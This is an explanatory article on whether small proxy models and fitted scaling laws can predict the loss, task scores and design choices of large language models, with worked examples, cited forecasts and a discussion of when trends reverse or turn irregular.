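# Can small-scale experiments predict how large AI models behave?

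## What is a small-scale proxy experiment, and what is it asked to predict?

In a small-scale proxy experiment, researchers train a small, cheap AI model (the *proxy model*) to learn something about a larger one (the *target model*). Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, run these experiments to decide which text to train on, how to build the network and how long to train it, and to estimate how good the finished model will be. To predict the larger model's results from the smaller one's, they mostly use *scaling laws*, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error or test score to its size, its data or the computation used to train it.

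Developers use proxies because full-size training runs are expensive. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is typically feasible to train the largest models only once, so a developer who picks a bad setting for the full-size run has no second try. Developers therefore have to test settings in other runs, which also take a good deal of money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. These estimates have wide error bars, and the rest of the spending went not only to proxies but also to synthetic data and models that nobody released. Still, development remains expensive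 despite the use of small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, think this is because researchers found very small models unreliable and moved to bigger ones. They attribute that unreliability mainly to poor tuning.

### Size, data, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The number of parameters, $N$, is the model's size. Developers split the training text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes in training. *Compute*, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and a common approximation is $C \approx 6ND$. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations by this approximation.

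In *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Pretraining loss* is the model's average error on text that the developer held out of training. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 0 if the model was certain of that token and about 2.3 if it gave it a probability of one in ten.

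Most people want a language model to do something useful, such as answer questions or write code, rather than to have a low loss. A *downstream task* is a test of such an ability. Besides size, most of what a developer can vary is either the data recipe or a hyperparameter. The *data recipe* is how the training text is chosen, filtered, mixed and repeated. *Hyperparameters* are settings of the training run, such as the learning rate, that are chosen by the developer rather than learned by the model.

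### The standard formula and an extrapolation

The formula for pretraining loss that most later work uses is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the *irreducible error*, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It should correspond to the unpredictability of text that even a perfect reader would face. The term in $N$ is the added loss from having finitely many parameters, and the term in $D$ is the added loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Each term is a *power law*, so a tenfold increase in $N$ (or $D$) always shrinks its term by the same factor, whatever the starting value. This type of formula, chosen before its constants have values, is called a *functional form*. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters,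 and adjusted the five constants until the formula matched the losses. They wanted to know how to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens to get the lowest loss, and they found that both should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

Here is an extrapolation with invented numbers. A developer trains three proxies, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens of the one before: 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, 1 billion on 20 billion, and 10 billion on 200 billion. Their losses are 3.40, 2.70 and 2.35, so the first increase in scale lowered the loss by 0.70 and the second by half as much, 0.35. If the gain halves again, a target with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens will lower the loss by another 0.175, to 2.175. If the halving continues indefinitely, the gains after the third proxy (0.175 + 0.0875 + …) add up to 0.35,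 so the floor $E$ is 2.00. Both exponents are then about 0.30, because $10^{-0.30}$ is about one half. Along this path the distance from the floor shrinks as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, here $C^{-0.15}$, so using a hundred times the compute halves that distance.

The arithmetic is easy, but the results are somewhat sensitive to small errors. If the middle run had come out at 2.72 instead of 2.70, the same steps would give a forecast of 2.15 and a floor of 1.91, so a change of 0.02 in one run moves the floor by 0.09. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, a 2026 paper, tested the Hoffmann formula on real runs outside the range of the fit and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The formula, however, was intended for choosing the split between parameters and tokens.

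Another weakness of the three invented runs is that parameters and tokens grew together, so nobody could tell how much each contributed. To separate their effects, a developer needs a *scaling ladder*, a series of models of increasing size trained by one recipe, with different training lengths at each size.

### From loss to a task score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a "ladder" of 16 small models to forecast the task scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four training lengths for each size. Training it took about one percent of the compute used to train the two larger models.

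Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy in two steps. For example, one question in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The model has to pick what happens next from four endings, and in the right one she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Bhagia and colleagues first computed a *task loss*, the negative log-probability that the model gives to the right ending, divided by the ending's length in bytes. They fitted the standard formula to that loss, with new constants for each task. Then they fitted a second curve from task loss to accuracy, taking the ending with the lowest loss as the model's answer. This second curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that is flat at both ends. A weak model has a high loss and accuracy near chance, while a strong one has a low loss and accuracy approaching 100 percent.

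The invented example can go through the same two steps. Let the test have four options, so that guessing scores 25 percent, and let accuracy depend on loss as

$$\text{Acc}(L) = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{10(L - 2.3)}}$$

The three proxies then score 25, 26 and 53 percent, and the forecast for the target is 83 percent. With the error of 0.02 in the middle run, the forecast would be 86 percent. The two smaller proxies score close to chance, so a developer who had trained only those could hardly fit the second curve. Researchers call it *emergence* when a score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises.

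Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy to within 2 percentage points on both targets for four of their eight tasks. When they skipped the loss and predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. But the two-step method can go wrong at either step. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they overestimated the task loss and therefore underestimated the accuracy. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a more recent forecast of the same type that was very close. For a larger model excluded from the fit, the predicted average over a set of tasks was 0.3837 and the observed average was 0.3865.

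When the intermediate loss is ordinary validation loss, the method assumes that average loss is enough to predict every task score and that the relationship between loss and score follows an S-curve (*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, 2026). The first assumption can fail. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), loss and task scores improved together during the first stage of training, but in the second stage lower final losses went with worse task scores, possibly because the training text no longer resembled the tasks. A task-specific loss avoids some of this problem, but it suits multiple-choice questions best. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that it is not obvious which loss to use for code that has to run or answers that the model has to write out.

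### Value, ranking and direction

The predictions so far have been numbers, but often a developer only needs to know which option is better. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) separates these two uses of small models. When small models are used to forecast a large model's score, the paper measures the relative error of the forecast. When they are used to choose between options, such as two data recipes, a developer trains a small model on each and picks the better one. The paper evaluates this use by *decision accuracy*, the share of all pairs of options for which the small models and the large models agree on which is better. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right. The study compares 25 data recipes, which makes 300 pairs.

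A third use of a proxy is to predict the direction of a trend, that is, whether the score will keep rising or start to fall. Neither of the two measures directly shows whether a forecast got the direction right, because a ten percent error counts the same whether the score rose more slowly than predicted or fell.

Any one of these three predictions can be right while the other two are wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the largest proxy scores 50 with recipe A and 46 with recipe B. Both scores have been rising with size, and the developer forecasts 55 for A and 50 for B at the target size. The table shows three possible outcomes.

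| Scores at target size | Value | Ranking | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 65, B 60 | 10 points too low for both | right | right |
| A 52, B 53 | within 3 points for both | wrong | right |
| A 48, B 45 | 5 to 7 points too high | right | wrong |

The closest forecast leads to the wrong purchase. The worst forecast doesn't harm the choice, because its error is the same for both options and cancels when you subtract one forecast from the other. Some developers rely on this cancellation. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), from Meta, describes a method for recommendation systems that predicts only the gap between a candidate and a baseline and leaves absolute performance to other tools.

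### Three kinds of reversal

A proxy experiment gets a direction or a ranking wrong when the result reverses between the experiment and the setting it was meant to predict. It helps to distinguish three kinds of reversal.

In a *scale reversal*, the score on one task changes direction as models grow. For example, it may improve up to a certain model size and then get worse. If performance gets worse with size, researchers call this *inverse scaling*.

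A *ranking reversal* occurs when the better of two options at small scale is the worse one at large scale. Similarly, walking to the corner shop is faster than driving there and finding parking, but driving is much faster for a trip to the next town.

In a *setting reversal*, a trend or comparison flips at the same scale because something else has changed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives an example from language models. It compares models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting their scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, against their validation loss. RedPajama looked like the better training data when the validation text was C4, but C4 looked better when the validation text was a collection of computer code. The comparison reversed because the new validation text changed each model's measured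 loss, even though the models and their CoQA scores stayed the same.

The same paper found smooth and predictable improvement on only 39 percent of 46 tasks, and it states that "Such qualitative changes can not be removed by a new functional form." A better type of curve may improve a forecast that is merely too high or too low. But a reversal often involves a *structural break*, a point beyond which the function that described the earlier part of a curve no longer applies, and small models may all fall before that point.

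### What a proxy result is evidence for

It would be wrong to conclude that a proxy experiment with a misleading result was a bad experiment. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that makes the point precise. Call the complete training recipe $\psi$, a change to it $a$, and the outcome $y$. The effect of the change is the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it:

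$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

Suppose a developer adds mathematical text to the training data of a 1-billion-parameter proxy, and the proxy's score on a reasoning test rises by 3 points. The developer could doubt this result for four reasons. The gain may be luck and vanish in a repeat run (*statistical validity*). Something other than the mathematical text may have raised the score (*internal validity*). The test may not measure what the developer means by reasoning (*construct validity*). Even if none of these problems applies, the same text may do nothing for a 90-billion-parameter model (*external validity*).

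Small models help address the first two doubts because they cost little to train, so the developer can train many of them and make the added text the only systematic difference between them. Using a small model does not normally make the third doubt any worse, since the change and the test stay the same. The experiment can therefore establish cause and effect at its own scale. The fourth question is whether the result carries over, which König and colleagues consider the key threat to proxy models. They call the proxy recipe $\psi'$ externally valid if $\tau(a, y; \psi) = \tau(a, y; \psi')$, meaning that the change has the same effect under both recipes. That is a strict condition. To choose between two options, it is enough for the two effects to have the same sign; in a ranking reversal, the signs differ. A scaling law allows the effect to change with size, as long as it changes predictably.

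König and colleagues argue that only additional experiments at a larger scale can verify that proviso, and that announcing a "scaling law" usually means *claiming* external validity. They still allow that theory can support an extrapolation and that a field can learn from experience which extrapolations hold. They say the laws for pretraining loss "work pretty well", but laws for other outcomes may not. Such experience is expensive to collect. Checking a proxy's choice between two recipes requires training the large model on both, which Heineman and colleagues note costs too much for most developers.

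## What have small experiments predicted correctly?

Small experiments have been best at predicting pretraining loss, sometimes for models trained with far more compute. König and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from smaller models trained with a thousandth of the compute. If parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate, a thousandfold increase in compute means about a 32-fold increase in each.

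Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, took on a harder version of the problem. Developers often train a model on more text than would be optimal for the compute they spend, because a small model with a long training run is cheaper to use afterwards than a big one. A forecast for such an *over-trained* model has to extrapolate in two directions at once: compute, and the number of tokens per parameter, $M = D/N$. Gadre and colleagues assumed that the two exponents in the standard formula are equal and rewrote it as

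$$L(C,M) = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

The bracket depends only on $M$, so over-training shifts the curve without changing the exponent on compute. The formula was fitted to five runs. Four had between 11 million and 411 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and one had 11 million parameters and 320 tokens per parameter. The formula then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter) to within 0.7 percent, using about 300 times less compute than training that model. The error was also 0.7 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens.

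The method used more compute than the factor of 300 suggests, because that factor counts only the five runs in the fit. Gadre and colleagues first trained 435 small models to find good settings for those runs, and they also ran smaller searches at the two target sizes.

An error of 0.7 percent is also larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. In the invented ladder of the previous section, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 7 percent, from 2.35 to 2.175. If the target run's loss had come out 0.7 percent too high, at 2.19, it would have matched the forecast for a run with about 1.7 times less compute. An error of 0.2 percent would correspond to a factor of about 1.2.

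### Forecasts fixed in advance

Gadre and colleagues tested their formula on 104 models they had trained themselves. Researchers who already know the target model's loss can adjust a fit until it matches, perhaps without noticing. Registering the forecast before the result comes in prevents this, and a few groups now do so.

The clearest success is Delphi, a scaling ladder that Will Held and the open lab Marin released in 2026. The model card for one of its proxies, Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, describes a recipe that turns a compute budget into a full set of model settings, a series of models trained by that recipe, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller ones. The budgets run from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. At each of the smaller budgets, the team trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones less text so that every run used the same compute. The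 model with the lowest loss showed the best balance between model size and training text for that budget. The team kept the runs at $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ operations out of the fit. The largest of these had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin, the preregistered forecast came within 0.2 percent of its final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

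Small experiments have also made accurate predictions outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for models of particle-physics data, fitted to runs of at most $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The researchers then trained five larger models, the biggest with 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The forecasts were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at worst.

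A much larger test is under way at Marin, which is training a model with 535 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for any one token. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared two forecasts for this run, both frozen in August 2026. The first was Marin's official scaling law, which extrapolates from four smaller runs. The second came from a general-purpose predictor for tables of numbers, which Li and Liu gave the same four runs plus five early measurements from the large run. On the next 14 measurements, the official law was off by 0.058 on average and Li and Liu's forecast by 0.022. But without the early measurements, their predictor did worse than the official law, with an error of 0.079.

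For a loss between 2 and 3, an error of 0.058 is 2 to 3 percent, far more than Delphi's 0.2 percent. But the comparison covers only the first 15 percent of training, so the official law could still be right about the final loss.

### Average task error

Forecasts of task scores have worked over smaller gaps. Gadre and colleagues added a second step that turns loss into *top-1 error*, the share of questions for which the model's first choice is wrong:

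$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

The constants $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to models whose loss and error are known. Using 20 times less compute than the target model, this fit predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tasks to within 0.05 percent of its actual value when the training text was RedPajama. For the over-trained model, the prediction was off by 3.6 percent. The fit included a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and without it the 0.05 percent discrepancy rose to 10.64 percent. Including that model is why the fit used only 20 times less compute than the target, compared with 300 times less for predicting loss.

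These figures are for an average over tasks, and the same method did much worse on individual tasks. The table gives the relative prediction errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on each of three collections of web text.

| Task | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| OpenBookQA | 17% | 8% | 2% |
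| HellaSwag | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

Averages are smoother partly because noise cancels. Suppose a model correctly answers half of the 500 questions in a test. The choice of questions alone gives that score a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If 17 such tests have independent errors, the standard error of their average is $2.2/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.5 points.

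Averaging also helps when the irregularities are real. If 17 tasks each jump from 25 to 75 percent accuracy at a different model size, their average climbs in 17 steps of about 3 points each, and a smooth curve fits it quite well. Averaging can't remove an error that all tasks share. For example, if the forecast of the loss is too high, the predicted scores will tend to all be wrong in the same direction. The 0.05 percent error was probably somewhat lucky, since the same procedure missed by 2.94 percent on RefinedWeb.

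A smooth average can hide a task that gets worse. If 16 tasks improve by 2 points and one gets worse by 10, the average still rises by 1.3 points. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that clean trends on combined test sets can conceal large differences between groups of texts. Gadre and colleagues had also picked their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance. They report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate their results. Still, the selection leaves out most cases of emergence, and when Lourie, Hu and Cho examined all 46 tasks individually, most did not improve smoothly.

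Bhagia and colleagues used a ladder of small models to predict a large model's performance on individual tasks, and succeeded for half of them. As an intermediate step they predicted the loss on each task, whereas Gadre and colleagues used the loss on general web text, which is probably less informative about any particular test.

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Delphi models used in the fit scored close to chance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) explains that Held therefore used models from outside the ladder to fit the relationship between loss and accuracy.

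### Comparing architectures by loss

A developer who wants a better network design, or *architecture*, may not need to forecast task scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities if their pretraining loss is equal. Lourie and colleagues, who build their method on this finding, report that it holds across changes in model size, hyperparameters, architecture and even how the models split text into tokens.

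To see why this is so useful, suppose that architectures A and B train on the same text and that A reaches every level of loss with less compute than B. Some unknown curve connects loss to the score on each task. With the data fixed, that curve is the same for both architectures, so A also reaches the score that belongs to any given loss with less compute. The curve may be flat for a long time and then jump, and the developer never has to know where. (If a task gets worse as loss falls, A gets to the bad score sooner too, so A is the better choice only for tasks that benefit from lower loss.)

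This argument fails when the training data change. A model trained on a lot of computer code may have the same loss on web text as a model trained on none, but it will write much better programs. Small experiments on data recipes therefore need different evidence from those on architectures.

Lourie and colleagues tried the approach on an old dispute about the transformer, the architecture of most language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total, and *normalization layers* keep the numbers in a manageable range. The original design normalized after each addition (*post-norm*). In 2018 Baevski and Auli normalized before each block's calculation instead (*pre-norm*), but researchers a year later still preferred post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of training text. The dispute lasted until 2020, when Xiong and colleagues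 showed mathematically why pre-norm makes the start of training easier.

Lourie and colleagues trained both versions with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, trying between 128 and 512 random combinations of hyperparameters at each size. Altogether, this took about as much compute as a few runs with a billion parameters. Pre-norm had the better scaling curve over the sizes they tested. They also plotted accuracy against loss for several tasks easy enough for models this small, and the results for both architectures followed the same trend, as they must for the argument to hold.

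Beyond those sizes, the prediction depended on how the curves were fitted. When each architecture got its own irreducible error, the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, but when the two shared one irreducible error, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm because scaling laws are most reliable near the data and because post-norm was harder to tune throughout. That seems reasonable, but they already knew the answer, and a researcher in 2018 with the same two plots might well have hesitated.

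The premise that lower loss predicts better task performance is also in some doubt. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite several works for the view that "lower loss does not reliably mean better task performance". It is therefore worth plotting accuracy against loss again for each new comparison, which takes little compute next to the training runs.

### Reproducing a large-model failure

Small models have also helped researchers study *training instabilities*, in which the loss suddenly spikes or climbs and may never recover. Large transformers had instabilities that did not appear in small models trained with the same settings. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) reproduced these failures in small models by raising the learning rate.

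One of these failures starts in *attention*, the part of a transformer that decides how much each token should draw on the others. The model multiplies the numbers that represent a token by one matrix to get a *query* and by another to get a *key*. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ represent the two tokens and $d$ is the length of the query. The model then turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, they get 73 and 27 percent of the weight. Now let both matrices double in size. The scores quadruple to 8 and 4, and the weights become 98 and 2 percent. Nearly all the attention goes to one token, which leaves the training procedure with little information about how to correct the scores.

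The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the matrices, so they can grow quickly when it is high. The scores grow with the product of the two matrices. In large models the scores can reach the dangerous range at an ordinary learning rate, and raising the rate in a small model brings its scores into the same range. A remedy that had stabilized large models also stabilized the small ones, which supports this explanation. The remedy, *qk-layernorm*, rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before they are multiplied, so growth in the matrices doesn't reach the scores.

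Later projects adopted the remedy of normalizing queries and keys. Gadre and colleagues found that it made their models less sensitive to the learning rate, so they could use one rate for their whole search. Delphi's models use it too.

But a small run gives this kind of warning only if someone puts it under stress. Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with largely the same recipe that had worked well at 8 billion. The loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and the team had to change the recipe mid-run. *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the loss spikes then vanished and the model returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens.

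### Smooth quantities, fixed recipes and limited gaps

Nearly all the successful numerical forecasts are of quantities that change gradually, such as pretraining loss. This loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so no single fact or skill can change it much. An accurate forecast of the loss therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of any one skill.

They also rely on a recipe whose rules stay the same between proxy and target, even if the values of individual settings change. Delphi's recipe, for instance, multiplies the learning rate by $(T_0/T)^{0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $T_0$ a reference value, so a hundred times more tokens cut the rate to about a quarter. Training can then become so regular that, in *Scaling with Collapse*, the entire loss curves of small and large models fall on top of each other after a simple rescaling, but only if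 the hyperparameters are optimal for the amount of data.

Changes in the data make predictions fail more badly. König and colleagues cite several studies in which scaling laws for model size and amount of data held only while the composition of the training text stayed the same. Gadre and colleagues tried to make their own scaling law fail by training on C4, a dataset filtered to contain English, and predicting the loss on other text. The predictions for computer code were often far off but, to their surprise, those for German were reliable, so it isn't always obvious beforehand which changes matter.

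Finally, the gap in compute was limited, ranging from about 20 times for average task error to about 1,000 times for DeepSeek's model. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show why a wider gap is risky even if the true curve never bends. They fitted the standard formula to four published ladders, including Delphi, in the usual way. Then they searched for other values of the formula's five constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

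Part of that spread comes from fitting procedures that stop before they find the best fit, but better fitting does not always remove the rest. On artificial data, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still gave forecasts that differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend that developers report the range of forecasts from all the curves that fit about equally well, instead of a single curve as they usually do now.

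## How often do task trends turn irregular or change direction?

Only 18 of 46 tasks (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably when Lourie, Hu and Cho examined them one at a time, using results released by Gadre and colleagues. They wanted to know whether irregular tasks were rare exceptions, because earlier findings conflicted. Several groups had found that task scores rise along a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, while others had found emergence and inverse scaling. Gadre and colleagues' own prediction errors reached 82 percent when they predicted single tasks instead of an average.

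### Six patterns in 46 tasks

Gadre and colleagues had tested their models with *few-shot prompting*, which puts some solved examples before each question. Lourie, Hu and Cho related the resulting accuracy to validation loss rather than model size, because models with the same loss tend to get similar task scores.

They then sorted the tasks into six patterns. The scores in this table are invented and are for a test with four options per question, where guessing gets 25 percent.

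| Pattern | What accuracy does as the loss improves | Invented scores of five models, from highest loss to lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | rises, with little variation around the trend | 27, 31, 36, 43, 52 |
| Inverse | falls | 48, 45, 41, 38, 34 |
| Nonmonotonic | switches between rising and falling | 30, 38, 44, 39, 33 |
| Noisy | rises, with large variation around the trend | 28, 39, 31, 47, 42 |
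| Trendless | stays flat, or is too noisy to show a trend | 26, 24, 27, 25, 26 |
| Breakthrough | stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | 25, 26, 25, 61, 63 |

If a developer had results from only the first three models in each row, the nonmonotonic task would look like the most promising of the six, and the breakthrough task would look the same as the trendless one.

The paper gives one total, 28, for the five irregular patterns together and leaves the breakdown to plots in its appendix. That total covers noisy, trendless and breakthrough tasks, which are hard to extrapolate but whose scores don't reverse direction. Scores on an inverse task may also fall steadily from the smallest model onwards, in which case the decline is already visible in small models. The nonmonotonic pattern best fits a change of direction, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, is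 an example.

Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by judgement, using definitions about as loose as those in the table. They chose not to use a formal rule because it would have tied the result to one type of curve, and because they thought researchers could disagree about the rule as easily as about individual tasks.

They did also fit a curve to every task and report how well it matched. For this they used the formula of Gadre and colleagues, rewritten for accuracy, which is one minus the error:

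$$\text{Acc}(L) = 1 - \epsilon + k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Plotting accuracy against $e^{-\gamma L}$ instead of $L$ turns this curve into a straight line. Researchers call this "linear" scaling. The measure of fit was $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that does no better than a flat line.

$R^2$ alone can't distinguish a task that gets steadily worse from one with no trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho required $k$ to be positive and $\gamma$ to be nonnegative, so the fitted accuracy cannot fall as the loss improves. The best fit for a task that gets steadily worse is therefore a flat line, with an $R^2$ of about 0, and a task with no trend also gets about 0. Someone has to look at the plot to tell the two apart.

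### How firm is the 39 percent?

The headline count is fairly sensitive to how much variation a reader allows before calling a task "noisy" instead of "predictable". If a more lenient reader moved five borderline tasks into the predictable group, the count would rise from 18 to 23 of 46, or exactly half. Lourie and colleagues had already reported the same 18 tasks in a July 2025 preprint that didn't contain the written definitions, so the definitions probably describe how they had already sorted the tasks, rather than a rule they set first and then applied.

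The 39 percent figure may not hold for other tasks or models, because the 46 tasks come from a single package of tests and all the models come from one team's training recipe. Even if the tasks were a random sample of all the tasks one might care about, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 25 to 53 percent.

Lourie, Hu and Cho anticipate the objection that they picked an unusual testbed. They point out that the training texts, validation texts and tasks all come from well-known sources, and that the tasks include established tests such as BoolQ, HellaSwag and parts of BIG-Bench. This is a good answer to the concern that irregular trends appear only in obscure tests, but it doesn't address whether other teams' models would behave differently on the same tests.

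The models were also small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and many of them must have been close to guessing on many of the tasks. Gadre and colleagues' 154-million-parameter model had scored less than 10 points above chance on the 29 tasks they left out of their average. Some of the irregularity may therefore come from weak models guessing, and a task that shows no trend up to 6.9 billion parameters could be a breakthrough task at 70 billion.

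This limitation is serious for a claim about language models in general, but it matters much less for a developer who wants to use small models as proxies, because that developer also has to work with weak models that are close to guessing. For that developer, the 39 percent is a rough estimate of how often a plot from small models shows a trend that one could sensibly extend. It doesn't measure how often the extended trend would be right, since Lourie, Hu and Cho did not train larger models to check.

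### Changing the validation text

The CoQA reversal in the first section came from comparing models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes some computer code. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted each model's accuracy on HellaSwag and CoQA first against its loss on held-out text from C4, then against its loss on 100 Programming Languages, a collection of source code.

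| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on 100 Programming Languages |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | both training texts give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

"Better" here means higher accuracy at the same loss. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the result on CoQA can reverse. One model is trained on C4 and the other on RedPajama, and both score 30 on CoQA.

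| Training text | CoQA score | Loss on C4 text | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| RedPajama | 30 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

When scores are plotted against loss on C4, the model trained on RedPajama scores 30 at a loss of 3.2, while models trained on C4 reach 30 only when their loss falls to 3.0, so RedPajama looks like the better training text. C4 looks better when scores are plotted against loss on code, because the model trained on C4 scores 30 at a loss of 2.6, while models trained on RedPajama reach 30 only at 1.6. Changing the validation text changes the two models' losses by different amounts but leaves both scores at 30.

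The distances probably differ because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training text. Training on RedPajama, which includes code, lowers a model's loss on code whether or not it improves the model at conversation. The loss on code is then low compared with the model's CoQA score, which makes RedPajama look worse on this type of plot. The same happens to C4 models when the validation text is C4. An appendix to the paper extends the comparison to the other tasks with the cleanest trends, and again the training text that looks best depends on the validation text.

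Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that developers cannot compare data recipes by their validation losses, or by scaling laws built on those losses. The result supports this well, because a developer's choice between C4 and RedPajama from the CoQA plots would depend on an arbitrary choice of validation text.

The result is weaker evidence about small and large models because it does not involve a change in scale. No model got worse at anything, and the flip is not evidence that RedPajama is better at one size and C4 at another. Training on each text with the same compute and comparing the CoQA scores directly would avoid the problem, because that comparison does not use validation loss.

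The flip also does little harm to a forecast for one fixed training text. Suppose the developer has chosen RedPajama and wants to predict a larger model's CoQA score. Losses are lower when measured on code than on C4, but the curve from loss to accuracy is also shifted toward lower loss by a matching amount. The two differences should largely cancel as long as the developer uses the same validation text in both steps of the forecast.

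### Ten tasks in two studies

Lourie, Hu and Cho also asked whether a task keeps its pattern when a different team trains and tests the models. Magnusson and colleagues (2025) had trained small models for *DataDecide*, a study of how to choose training text, and ten of their tasks also appear in the results of Gadre and colleagues. To plot both sets of models on the same axis, Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on C4's validation text for 200 *checkpoints*, or saved copies of models, from *DataDecide*. The checkpoints covered five model sizes between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, five training texts and eight points in training.

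They left out one of the ten tasks, SIQA, because its answer key contained wrong answers in the testing software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments. Such errors can lower a model's score as the model improves. Of the other nine tasks, they singled out three whose trends differed between the studies.

The first was MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose in both studies, but the trends differed greatly in shape and in how noisy they were.

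CommonsenseQA changed more. Its trend was nonmonotonic for the models of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean scaling law for those of Magnusson and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain this, including the models' architectures. Magnusson and colleagues always used five curated examples in the prompt, while the software used by Gadre and colleagues varied the number from task to task. The studies may also have differed in whether the model saw the options as a list or had to complete a sentence. Finally, Gadre and colleagues used a version of CommonsenseQA with fewer answer options. This makes guessing more successful (25 percent with four options, say, instead of 20 percent with five), but it should mostly raise the curve without changing its shape. Because so many things differed at once, we can't tell from this comparison which of them made the trend nonmonotonic.

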